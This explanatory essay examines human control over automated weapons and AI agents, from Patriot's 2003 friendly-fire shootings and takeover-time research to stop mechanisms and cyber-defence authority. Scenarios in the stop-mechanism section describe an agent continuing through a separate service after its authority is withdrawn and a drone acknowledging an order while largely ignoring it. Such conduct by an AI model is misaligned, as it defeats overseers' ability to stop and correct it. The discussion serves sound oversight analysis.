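When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it by these characteristics. If the object appears hostile, the software calculates how to hit it and chooses a weapon. In fully automatic mode, it then launches the weapon while the crew watches on displays and can interrupt. NAVSEA, the navy's command for ships and their combat systems, says the process takes seconds from detection to engagement.

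The crew can block the launch by writing the rules so that the system needs an operator's permission to engage, or by turning a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the missile launchers. Montgomery reports that the navy does both and so normally keeps a person in the loop. The captain customarily decides whether to use lethal force but may delegate some responsibilities to a tactical action officer.

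Combat-systems operators whom Montgomery interviewed did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself. Much of their distrust came from a poor understanding of how its rules interact. They also distrusted its inputs, because they knew that coastlines and turbulent air can make a radar report objects that do not exist or miss objects that do. A person who approves a shot from the same radar picture needs information from another source to correct such an error.

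Crews of Patriot, the US Army's land-based air-defence missile system, choose at their consoles how much control to give the machine. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an officer and an enlisted operator in the control station select automatic or semi-automatic engagement under their unit's standing procedures. In semi-automatic mode, they choose and engage targets that the system has detected. In automatic mode, the system does both, and they mainly monitor it, although they can override it manually. Identification has a separate automatic or manual setting, so a crew can let the system fire while still deciding who is an enemy, or the reverse.

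Patriot's software determines which objects are hostile and in what order to engage them. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes how the software shows operators the result and then, depending on the mode, either carries out the engagements or waits for a command. An operator can still abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks the automatic mode was poorly suited to the weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the mode's engagement logic to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a very high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where objects are much easier to misclassify. Its automatic mode is also nearly all-or-nothing, and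 the crew can adjust what the system is doing at only a few points. The army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step.

Crews can also leave the engagement setting on automatic and put the launchers on standby, so that the system is authorised to fire but cannot. If the system is already tracking a target, returning the launchers to ready then has the same effect as an order to fire. A misunderstanding of this kind preceded one of Patriot's two shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003. When several settings together determine whether an air defence system fires, anyone who changes one has to know how the others are set.

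Phalanx is an automatic gun that American warships use as their last defence against missiles. In manual mode, the gun recommends firing and an operator fires it. In automatic mode, the gun searches, picks the threat, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. The crew controls it from a panel near the gun or from the ship's combat information centre, and can override it to make it break off from a target.

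Published ranges for an older version of Phalanx allow a rough estimate of its veto window. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that in automatic control the gun ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards and engages at 4,000. If the crew first learns of a missile at 10,000 yards, the veto window lasts while the missile covers the next 6,000 yards, or about 5.5 kilometres. That takes about 18 seconds at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, and about five and a half seconds at 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound.

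In those seconds the operator has to notice the threat, recognise that the gun has made a mistake and reach the control. The operator can still stop the gun later, between bursts, but the faster missile would cover the last 4,000 yards in less than four seconds. If the operator halts the gun to check an object and it turns out to be a missile, the ship has probably lost its last chance to shoot it down.

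### Aircraft that take over from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from a pilot for a few seconds to prevent a crash. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in September 2014. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency pull-up and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the software rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns the controls to the pilot. Defence Blog reports that the pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system.

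A fixed altitude could not serve as this trigger, because the height needed for recovery depends on speed and dive angle. SOFREP, a military news site, describes a training flight in which a student pilot was diving and did not respond to the instructor's calls to recover. Auto GCAS began its pull-up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and the aircraft had fully recovered less than 30 seconds after the loss of control. Popular Science reports another case, over Nevada, in which the software took over at about 2,600 feet after an F-16 pilot had passed out.

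A simple formula explains much of this variation. An aircraft that pulls up with a constant acceleration a follows an arc of radius r = v²/a, where v is its speed. Before it is level, it loses a height of

h = (v²/a)(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the dive angle. At 652 knots, or 335 metres per second, and an assumed acceleration of five times gravity, the radius is about 2,300 metres. In a 60-degree dive the aircraft loses half of that, roughly 1,150 metres or 3,800 feet. At half the speed it would lose only a quarter as much. The formula leaves out the time needed to roll level, the opposing pull of gravity and any safety margin, so the real trigger has to come earlier.

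The software must not pull up much earlier, though. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground or fly close to it on purpose. If the software pulls up when the pilot was about to do so anyway, engineers call that a nuisance activation. In combat it could spoil an attack or carry the aircraft up into an enemy's view. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the mission second and preventing collisions third. Waiting until the last safe moment also gives a conscious pilot as long as possible to act first.

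Auto GCAS has a good record of saving aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own account, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots for the F-16. The evidence is unusually convincing where the pilot was unconscious, since nobody else could have pulled the aircraft up. A disoriented pilot might have recovered unaided, although with seconds left that was often unlikely.

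According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% calls for more caution, because the laboratory developed the system and the figure describes what it should be able to do. A count of saves also leaves out nuisance activations, in which the software interrupts a pilot who was in full control. SOFREP's writer interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. This suggests that it doesn't often pull up unnecessarily, but the interviews don't provide a measured rate.

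Auto GCAS can have this much authority because its task is narrow. It reacts to a single danger, which engineers can describe exactly, and it has a single response, which seldom endangers anybody else. It also does not need the pilot to respond quickly when it returns control. A pilot who has blacked out may still be unconscious after the manoeuvre ends, but the software keeps checking the flight path and can intervene again.

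An AI agent that flies an aircraft in combat needs control for minutes and has to choose among many manoeuvres. In September 2023, such an agent flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments, in practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and according to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA announced the tests in April 2024 but did not disclose which side won, so the result is evidence more about safe flying than about fighting skill.

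Tests in 2025 moved to combat at longer range. Between 28 May and 3 June, Centaur, an AI agent made by the German defence company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights. It manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and signalled when to fire, but the pilot in the cockpit decided whether to shoot and could take back control. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Public information about the flights comes from Helsing and Saab, which builds the Gripen, and both companies hope to sell the result.

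Uncrewed combat aircraft have no safety pilot. In February 2026, the American company General Atomics announced that its YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter for the US Air Force, had flown with mission software from another firm, Collins Aerospace. An operator on the ground activated the software and sent it commands for more than four hours. The operator gave the aircraft tasks, which could be changed during the flight, rather than steering it with a stick. The company presented the test as a success, but that does not show what would have happened if the software had misbehaved and the operator had needed to step in.

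An operator on the ground is less able to take over from the agent than the pilots of the X-62A and the Gripen were. Those pilots could feel the aircraft move and cut off the agent with a switch that no enemy could jam. A ground operator relies on a radio link to receive information and send commands, and cannot take over while the link is down.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Many attack drones in Ukraine lose the link to their pilot shortly before impact. The pilot steers by live video, but as the drone descends, hills, trees and buildings block the signal, and the target may carry a jammer. Without guidance, the drone drifts or crashes. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone during the final approach.

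The pilot finds a target, such as a parked armoured vehicle, and marks it on the screen. The software on the drone stores the marked part of the image, looks for the same pattern in each new frame and corrects the course to keep the drone aimed at it. Depending on the design, the software takes over when the pilot tells it to or when the signal disappears. The pilot is in the loop when choosing the target but out of the loop during the final approach.

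The handover usually cannot be reversed, mainly because an order to break off would have to travel over the link that has just failed. The signal is also unlikely to return, because the drone is flying towards the jammer or descending further behind the obstacle. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers the last 400 metres in about 14 seconds. Even if the video came back halfway, the pilot would have only seven seconds to see what had changed, decide what to do and regain control of a diving aircraft.

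Designers can program the software to abandon the attack if it loses the target, but this condition is set in advance and does not give control back to the pilot. It also does not cover the worst case. If a bus drives in front of the armoured vehicle, the software may lose the target and break off, but if the pattern-matching switches from the vehicle to the bus, the software does not detect the error and continues the attack.

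Research traces weapons that work on this principle back to an American torpedo of 1943 that homed in on the sound of German submarines. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target, and it uses the same label when the person has selected only a specific group of targets. One cluster bomb that the US Air Force used in Iraq in 2003 releases 40 small munitions over an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet, and each picks its own armoured vehicle. The bomb has the same label as the drone with its single marked vehicle, although its munitions have much more choice of target.

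Documented practice in Ukraine is mostly of this limited kind. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief supports some pre-authorisation but describes full autonomy as rare. According to the piece, most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance. The drones of Operation Spiderweb, described earlier, went further because they could choose among targets within groups that the operators had selected.

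The same article describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, as able to detect and destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception. This describes what the Octopus is meant to do, and does not establish how often it succeeds or what it hits by mistake. The wider use of terminal guidance is also hard for outsiders to verify, because the software takes over when the video stops and the impact destroys the drone along with any recording on board. An observer who later finds a wrecked vehicle cannot easily tell whether a pilot or the software steered the drone over the last 400 metres.

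A manufacturer's hit rate therefore means little without the number of launches, the strength of the jamming and the share of attacks in which the software flew the last stretch. That share matters because a drone that loses its link a second before impact will usually hit a parked vehicle even if nothing is steering it.

### The dispute over pre-authorisation

The case for pre-authorisation is strongest when there is no time to ask a person or no link to ask over. Phalanx leaves about five seconds to respond to a fast missile, and a jammed drone cannot contact its operator. Requiring approval in such cases effectively means deciding not to act. In 2003, after the US Army's Patriot system hit a second friendly aircraft, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission,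 and judges that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

Refusing a machine permission to fire can therefore lead to deaths too. The Cipher Brief's article argues that if a person has to approve every interception in a mass drone attack, more civilians and soldiers may die than if a supervised system fires by itself under rules set beforehand. This is plausible, but it depends on how many drones would get through and how often the system would hit something friendly, and the article gives no figures for either. Montgomery makes a similar case with a fictional story in which the crew of an American destroyer has less than five seconds to react, and supersonic missiles hit the ship because its captain had set Aegis to wait for permission. The story illustrates the danger well, but she chose the timing to make that point.

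The main objection is that broad limits leave the machine with choices that nobody foresaw. A commander who permits fire at "fast inbound objects that do not answer as friends" is thinking of missiles, but a battle-damaged friendly fighter hurrying home to land with a dead transponder also fits that description. The machine would be following the rule exactly if it shot at this aircraft, even though nobody had decided that it should.

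Adding more rules may not solve the problem, because rules interact. Twenty doctrine statements form 190 pairs, and each pair could overlap or conflict in some situation, so operators' poor understanding of how the rules work together is a serious problem. Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard shows that the same permission can also be sensible in one environment and reckless in another.

Work, who favours more capable autonomous weapons, replies that people misidentify targets too. He cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and most of those errors were human. He also suggests that better automatic data processing might have prevented the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Machines should be compared with real people, who make mistakes. But software that identifies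 targets better could also advise a person who still decides whether to fire, so this argument supports pre-authorisation only where that person would have no time to use the advice.

Both sides could agree on much if they argued about particular places instead of weapons in general. CAPTOR had broad freedom in water where almost nothing but a submarine could set it off. LOCAAS would have had similar freedom over land full of vehicles, and the Pentagon refused it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* allows such distinctions because it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fixing one level for every weapon. A ship far out at sea with no friendly aircraft nearby is closer to the CAPTOR case, while an airbase where helicopters come and go is closer to the LOCAAS case, even if both use the same gun.

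Tighter limits reduce the number of unforeseen choices, but each can weaken the defence. A smaller sector lets some attackers pass, and a cap on shots may stop the guns from firing at the last wave. With a short duration, the commander only has to predict the next few minutes and has to look at the situation again before renewing the permission, but the attack may outlast it. If the airbase commander's permission for automatic fire runs out after ten minutes with twelve drones still inbound, the guns stop, and an operator who has only been watching has to deal with all twelve at once.

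## Returning control to a person in time

When an operator suddenly has to deal with twelve drones, the delay comes before they press any button. They have to notice that the guns have stopped, work out which objects are attackers and how close they are, and choose what to do about each one. A commander can hand the guns to the software with one switch because the software has tracked every object from the start, but an operator taking them back may need half a minute before they can use them effectively.

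A person who has only been supervising a machine takes longer to catch up, because they lose attention, understanding and skill. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Attention can fade within a single watch, because it is hard to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. After the Patriot shootings of 2003, the general who ran the US Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that there is also considerable evidence that supervisors lose understanding, since they detect abnormal events later and then need longer to respond properly. Operators also get less practice doing the work themselves, so their skills fade, though more slowly.

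A person can also be wrong about who has control, which is called mode confusion. An operator at the airbase who wrongly believes the guns need approval to fire may still be studying an object when the guns shoot at it. If the operator instead believes the guns are on automatic when they need approval, an attacking drone may get through while the operator waits for them to fire. In both cases the operator sees no reason to take over, so quick reactions don't help.

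### Four steps before a deadline

The time budget is the time between a warning and the last moment at which a response still works. A person can take over successfully only if

noticing + understanding + choosing + acting ≤ time budget

Suppose a radar detects a missile 12 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second (all numbers here are invented). It will arrive in 40 seconds. An interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, so the operator has to launch within 25 seconds. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the warning, 12 to understand the situation, 6 to choose a response and 2 to act. That adds up to 23 seconds, leaving 2 to spare.

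The operator spends more than half of the time understanding the situation. A display that halved this time would save six seconds, while a button that worked twice as fast would save only one. The missile's speed matters even more. At 600 metres per second, it would arrive in 20 seconds and the operator would have only 5 seconds to act. The last chance to launch would pass after the operator had studied the display for just two seconds.

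A second missile quickly uses up the margin. The times in the table are counted from the first warning and apply to an operator who deals with the first missile first and notices the second while still busy. In the better case, the operator already understands the situation for both missiles and only has to repeat choosing and acting. In the worse case, the operator has to study the second missile for another 12 seconds.

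| Second missile appears | Latest useful launch against it | Launch if one assessment covers both | Launch if it needs its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 25 s | 31 s, too late | 43 s, too late |
| 10 s later | 35 s | 31 s, in time | 43 s, too late |
| 20 s later | 45 s | 31 s, in time | 43 s, in time |

The second missile can also endanger the response to the first, because the first launch comes too late if the second missile's alarm distracts the operator for more than two seconds.

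The calculations so far assume that the operator always takes exactly 23 seconds, but a real person's time would vary. Suppose the times are normally distributed, with an average of 23 seconds and a standard deviation of 6 seconds. The operator would then miss the 25-second deadline in about 37% of attacks, even against a single missile. To launch in time in 95% of attacks, the operator would need about 33 seconds, and the radar would have to detect the missile at 14.4 kilometres.

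### What driving experiments have measured

Research on automated driving has produced the most data on how long people take to regain control. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. An alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers record how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean and median times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, a 60-second countdown announced the takeover, and drivers took 19.8 seconds on average,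 with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because most other conditions stay the same.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
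| Takeover that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies for each comparison.

Drivers with a longer time budget took longer to take over. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Measured takeover times therefore partly reflect the driver's choice, and a fast response under pressure does not show that the driver understood the situation. Radlmayr and Bengler, who reviewed eleven studies, linked longer budgets to better takeovers and judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds.

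In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when no hazard was present. The drivers had been either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper, and those reading were slower and their response times varied more. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the participants were between 20 and 52 years old, drove at a simulated 70 miles per hour and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average.

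The meta-analysis gives another reason to do so. Across its studies, the average and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slowed people down usually made them less predictable too. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, point out that some individuals may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from such outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

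Some of these patterns should hold for military crews, since there is no obvious reason a soldier would respond better than a driver to a purely visual warning or be less hindered by full hands. The times are much harder to transfer. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and no participants were under fire. Trained crews are on duty to watch for threats, so they may notice a warning and act on it faster than a driver reading a newspaper.

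Understanding and choosing, however, are probably harder in air defence. A driver can look at the road, while a missile crew mostly sees symbols assigned by software, and an enemy may be trying to make those symbols wrong. A driver can often brake before knowing exactly what is ahead, but a missile crew has no such safe first reaction, since both firing and holding fire can kill people. The work may also involve two people. In a Patriot crew, according to class slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an officer identifies the target and decides, while an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. The average of 2.72 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how long an air-defence crew needs, and it would be risky to use it as the human response time in the earlier formula for how long a machine should wait.

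### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings.

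The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their software identified hostile missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including failure to answer an electronic friend-or-foe query. The descending Tornado matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and did not answer the query. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

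Little else on their screens could have corrected the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. Their encrypted friend-or-foe system worked, but they did not have the codes for a simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew did not know about.

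A minute is more than twice the time budget in the missile example. The crew had time to act but lacked the information to understand what they were seeing, and studying the same symbol for longer would not have provided it. Waiting could still have saved the Tornado. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also concentrated on recognising generic threats, with too little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. The board found a similar fault in the software, whose criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad.

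The American investigation focused more on the aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the friend-or-foe failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. A working transponder would have prevented this engagement, as the British board agreed. But transponders sometimes fail, and narrower criteria and better communications would also protect aircraft when that happens.

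The British summary does not give the battery's firing mode, but it describes a crew that decided and launched, which suggests that a person approved the shot. Hawley describes the second case in detail, and the mode there is clearer. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before every launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the engagement setting on automatic.

On 2 April 2003, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter instead, and the pilot died.

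This was mode confusion. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were on automatic, so an order meant to keep control with people gave it to the machine. In Central Command's simpler account, given in a press report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the coordination centre above it then made the same mistake. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. In both accounts, a second level of command failed to catch the error.

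An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found that the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unjustified. To abort it, the director would have had to realise first that an order to prepare had caused a launch, and then that the target was false, all in the time left before the interceptor's flight ended.

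The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 missions but 18% of the units' eleven engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, software can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it fires.

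The board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be very isolated. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which did not suit airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

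In research for the Army, Hawley (2007) puts much of the responsibility on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* reports that operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines more than in judgement. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The operators trusted the system too much, a form of automation bias, largely because the Army had taught them to.

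Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so this analysis also vindicates his own advice. The Defense Science Board's similar conclusions make the analysis more credible. However, neither Hawley nor the Board compared crews with different training or in different modes, so nobody knows whether better training alone would have prevented either shooting. More human involvement would also take time, which crews rarely have against ballistic missiles.

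### What a working stop requires

The director in 2003 could at least have ended the engagement with a command to one missile. An AI agent may have passed parts of its task to other programs, which keep working after the agent has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator discovers unreliable data and withdraws the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another software agent continues to change shipments through a separate service.

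A stop therefore has to withdraw authority from every program to which the agent has delegated work and from every task still in a queue. The operator also needs confirmation from records the agent cannot alter, such as those of the systems that grant permissions and carry out orders, because the agent's own report that it has stopped is not enough. Without those records, the operator does not know whether the agent is still under control. The article argues that the agent's permissions should then shrink, rather than stay in place until someone proves that something is wrong.

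The operator must detect the problem, decide to intervene, get the order through and confirm its effect before the harm occurs. The article describes a case from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation. The institute ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and it found no resulting real-world harm. An hour was fast enough in that case but would be too slow against a missile that arrives in 40 seconds. When events move too fast for people to respond, the article recommends setting limits in advance and enforcing them with mechanisms that the agent cannot change.

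The agent also needs a safe state, a way to behave after it loses authority. A surveillance drone might fly home, but an anti-aircraft gun in the middle of an attack has no equally safe option. The airbase crew could prepare a fallback in which the guns keep firing automatically in a sector closed to friendly aircraft and need approval to fire anywhere else. But if the agent was stopped because the classifier failed, even this limited automatic fire may be dangerous. The crew would then need another way to aim the guns, and enough practice to use it. People will be reluctant to press a stop button if nobody can do the work without the software.

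*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes reducing a military agent's authority in steps. Software would calculate six scores between 0 and 1, including how closely the agent's beliefs match the operator's and how strongly it responds to corrections. The lowest score would determine what the agent may do. Above 0.8 it would work normally, between 0.4 and 0.6 it could take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it would go into a predefined safe state. The limits would be outside the agent's decision-making so that it could not plan around them.

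Sahoo illustrates the proposal with an invented mission by eight surveillance drones. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Five minutes later, the commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The lowest score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the mission returns to normal after 45 minutes.

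In the example, the drone accepted the order and then largely ignored it, a failure that an ordinary confirmation message would not reveal. The proposed score for obeying corrections did not trigger a restriction either. Its formula divides the 40% response by a target of 60%, giving 0.67, which is above the alert level of 0.6. A different score, for the gap between the agent's beliefs and the operator's, triggered the restriction. Sahoo reports no test of the system, and the scenario lasts 45 minutes, so it does not show whether the method would work in an air-defence engagement.

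### Helping the person catch up

Operators have more time to take over when a warning comes earlier or is easier to notice. The driving studies support using sound or vibration, although a gun crew surrounded by noise may gain less from it than a driver in a quiet simulator. Drivers also responded faster when they could anticipate a takeover. At the airbase, the software could warn the crew two minutes before the permission for automatic fire expires. But it can warn them only about limits it can detect. The Patriot software misclassified the Tornado as a missile and did not detect the error, so it had nothing to warn the crew about.

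A handover summary could shorten the longest step, understanding the situation. In Sahoo's proposal, agents briefly describe their situation to the operator at fixed intervals and after important changes. An agent that misses one of these reports may take only reversible actions until contact returns. If a good summary cut this step in the missile example from 12 seconds to 7, the operator would have 7 seconds to spare instead of 2. A second missile that appeared at the same time would still get through, because the launch against it would come after 26 seconds, one second too late.

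Summaries can also make a wrong answer easier to accept. The Patriot crew could have received a clear summary, such as "anti-radiation missile, approaching, no friendly reply." A more useful summary would have added that one set of friend-or-foe codes was missing and that the battery had no data link to headquarters. In the F/A-18 case, the most important information was what the system would do next. A message that the batteries would fire as soon as their launchers were ready might have prevented the launch, but only if it had appeared at the battalion's command post, which gave the order.

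In a gradual transfer, the operator takes back control in stages. The airbase crew could take back one quiet sector while the guns stay on automatic in the others, or check the software's identifications for a minute before taking over the firing. This gives the operator time to rebuild an understanding of the situation while the defence continues. But each intermediate stage adds a mode that people can confuse with the others. Patriot's combination of automatic engagement and launchers on standby was an improvised intermediate stage, and it led directly to the loss of the F/A-18. A gradual transfer therefore needs a display that shows everyone who controls each sector and function. It also needs time, and in the missile example only two seconds are available.

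Practising manual work addresses the loss of skill, but it takes time from other duties and may reduce routine performance. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover, but this was measured within an experiment and does not show how well skill lasts over months. The content of the practice also matters, because a crew that rehearses the same drill learns to carry it out quickly, and the Patriot crew did this when they fired at the Tornado. The Defense Science Board therefore wanted simulations to include confusing situations and surprises. Hawley adds that such extreme situations, in which a skilled person is most needed, are difficult to reproduce in a simulator.

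After 2003, the Army added cases like the two shootings to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer, and that people still did not stay in these jobs long enough to become truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

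## Sharing control with AI agents in cyber defence

Fast handovers are less dangerous on a computer network than in air defence, because a defender who disconnects the wrong computer can usually reconnect it within minutes, while a Patriot missile strike on an aircraft cannot be undone. They are also easier to arrange, because many of the defender's actions are already software commands. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) lists blocking an internet address, isolating a machine and revoking a user's access among the steps that existing tools can take with little human input.

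Attackers are getting faster. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected attackers who were using its model Claude to break into several networks at once with little human direction. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defenders must now react to attacks that advance as fast as a language model can write. The technology company WWT says in *The Speed Problem* that a sequence of steps that once took a skilled attacker days or weeks now takes minutes. WWT has an interest in that claim because it has an Army contract to develop automated defences.

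Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks, received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Checking every alert for five minutes would take about 47 analysts working eight-hour shifts. While an alert waits, an intruder may copy files. The best argument for letting software act first is that an intruder's gains are often permanent, while most of the defender's first moves can be reversed. Quick isolation doesn't help against an intruder nobody has noticed, however, and the same article cites an average of 204 days for organisations to identify a breach.

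### One intrusion from alert to recovery

Suppose a maintenance planner's account logs in at the airbase at 02:10 and from another continent at 02:25. This triggers what security teams call an "impossible traveler" alert. It may be a false alarm, since some privacy services make a user appear to be abroad. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study, the head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already uses a language model to help sort such alerts.

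An AI agent at the base collects the login records and checks what the account has done. The foreign session has opened files that the planner never uses, and the planner's laptop has started contacting other machines. The agent ends both sessions, blocks the foreign address for an hour and isolates the laptop. Isolation cuts the laptop off from everything except the defenders' console, so the defenders can still examine and reconnect it. The agent then reports to the analyst on duty.

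Minutes later, the agent finds similar signs on the computer that holds the flight plans for that morning's missions. It asks the analyst before doing anything to this machine, because disconnecting it could ground aircraft.

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sort it and compare it with earlier ones | Changing the rules for which alerts to ignore |
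| Investigation | Read records and trace the account's activity | Judging whether a mission or secret exercise explains the activity |
| Isolation | End sessions, block an address for an hour, isolate an ordinary laptop | Isolating the flight-planning computer |
| Recovery | Check backups and prepare a clean copy of the software | Erasing the laptop, and reconnecting any machine |

A person needs to decide whether to reconnect an isolated machine, because doing so can let the intruder back in. Before reconnecting it, the analyst has to know that the alert was false or that the machine is clean.

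This division gives the agent more authority than the US Army has described for its own tools. In *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an officer explains that the Army's NimbusAI software finds the threat, while the soldier assesses it and decides how to intercept it.

### Ranking actions by reversibility and harm

A defender can rank actions by how quickly someone could undo them and how much harm they would do if the alert were false. The scheme below is an illustration and not an official standard.

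| Action | How reversible | Harm if the alert is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | Nothing to undo | Very little | Agent |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Ends by itself | Some users lose a service | Agent |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Within minutes | One person can't work | Agent, and a person can reverse it |
| Patch a server in use | Within hours, if all goes well | The server may fail | Person |
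| Isolate a computer that a mission needs | The connection within minutes, the mission perhaps never | Delayed or cancelled flights | Person, unless a commander has pre-authorised it |
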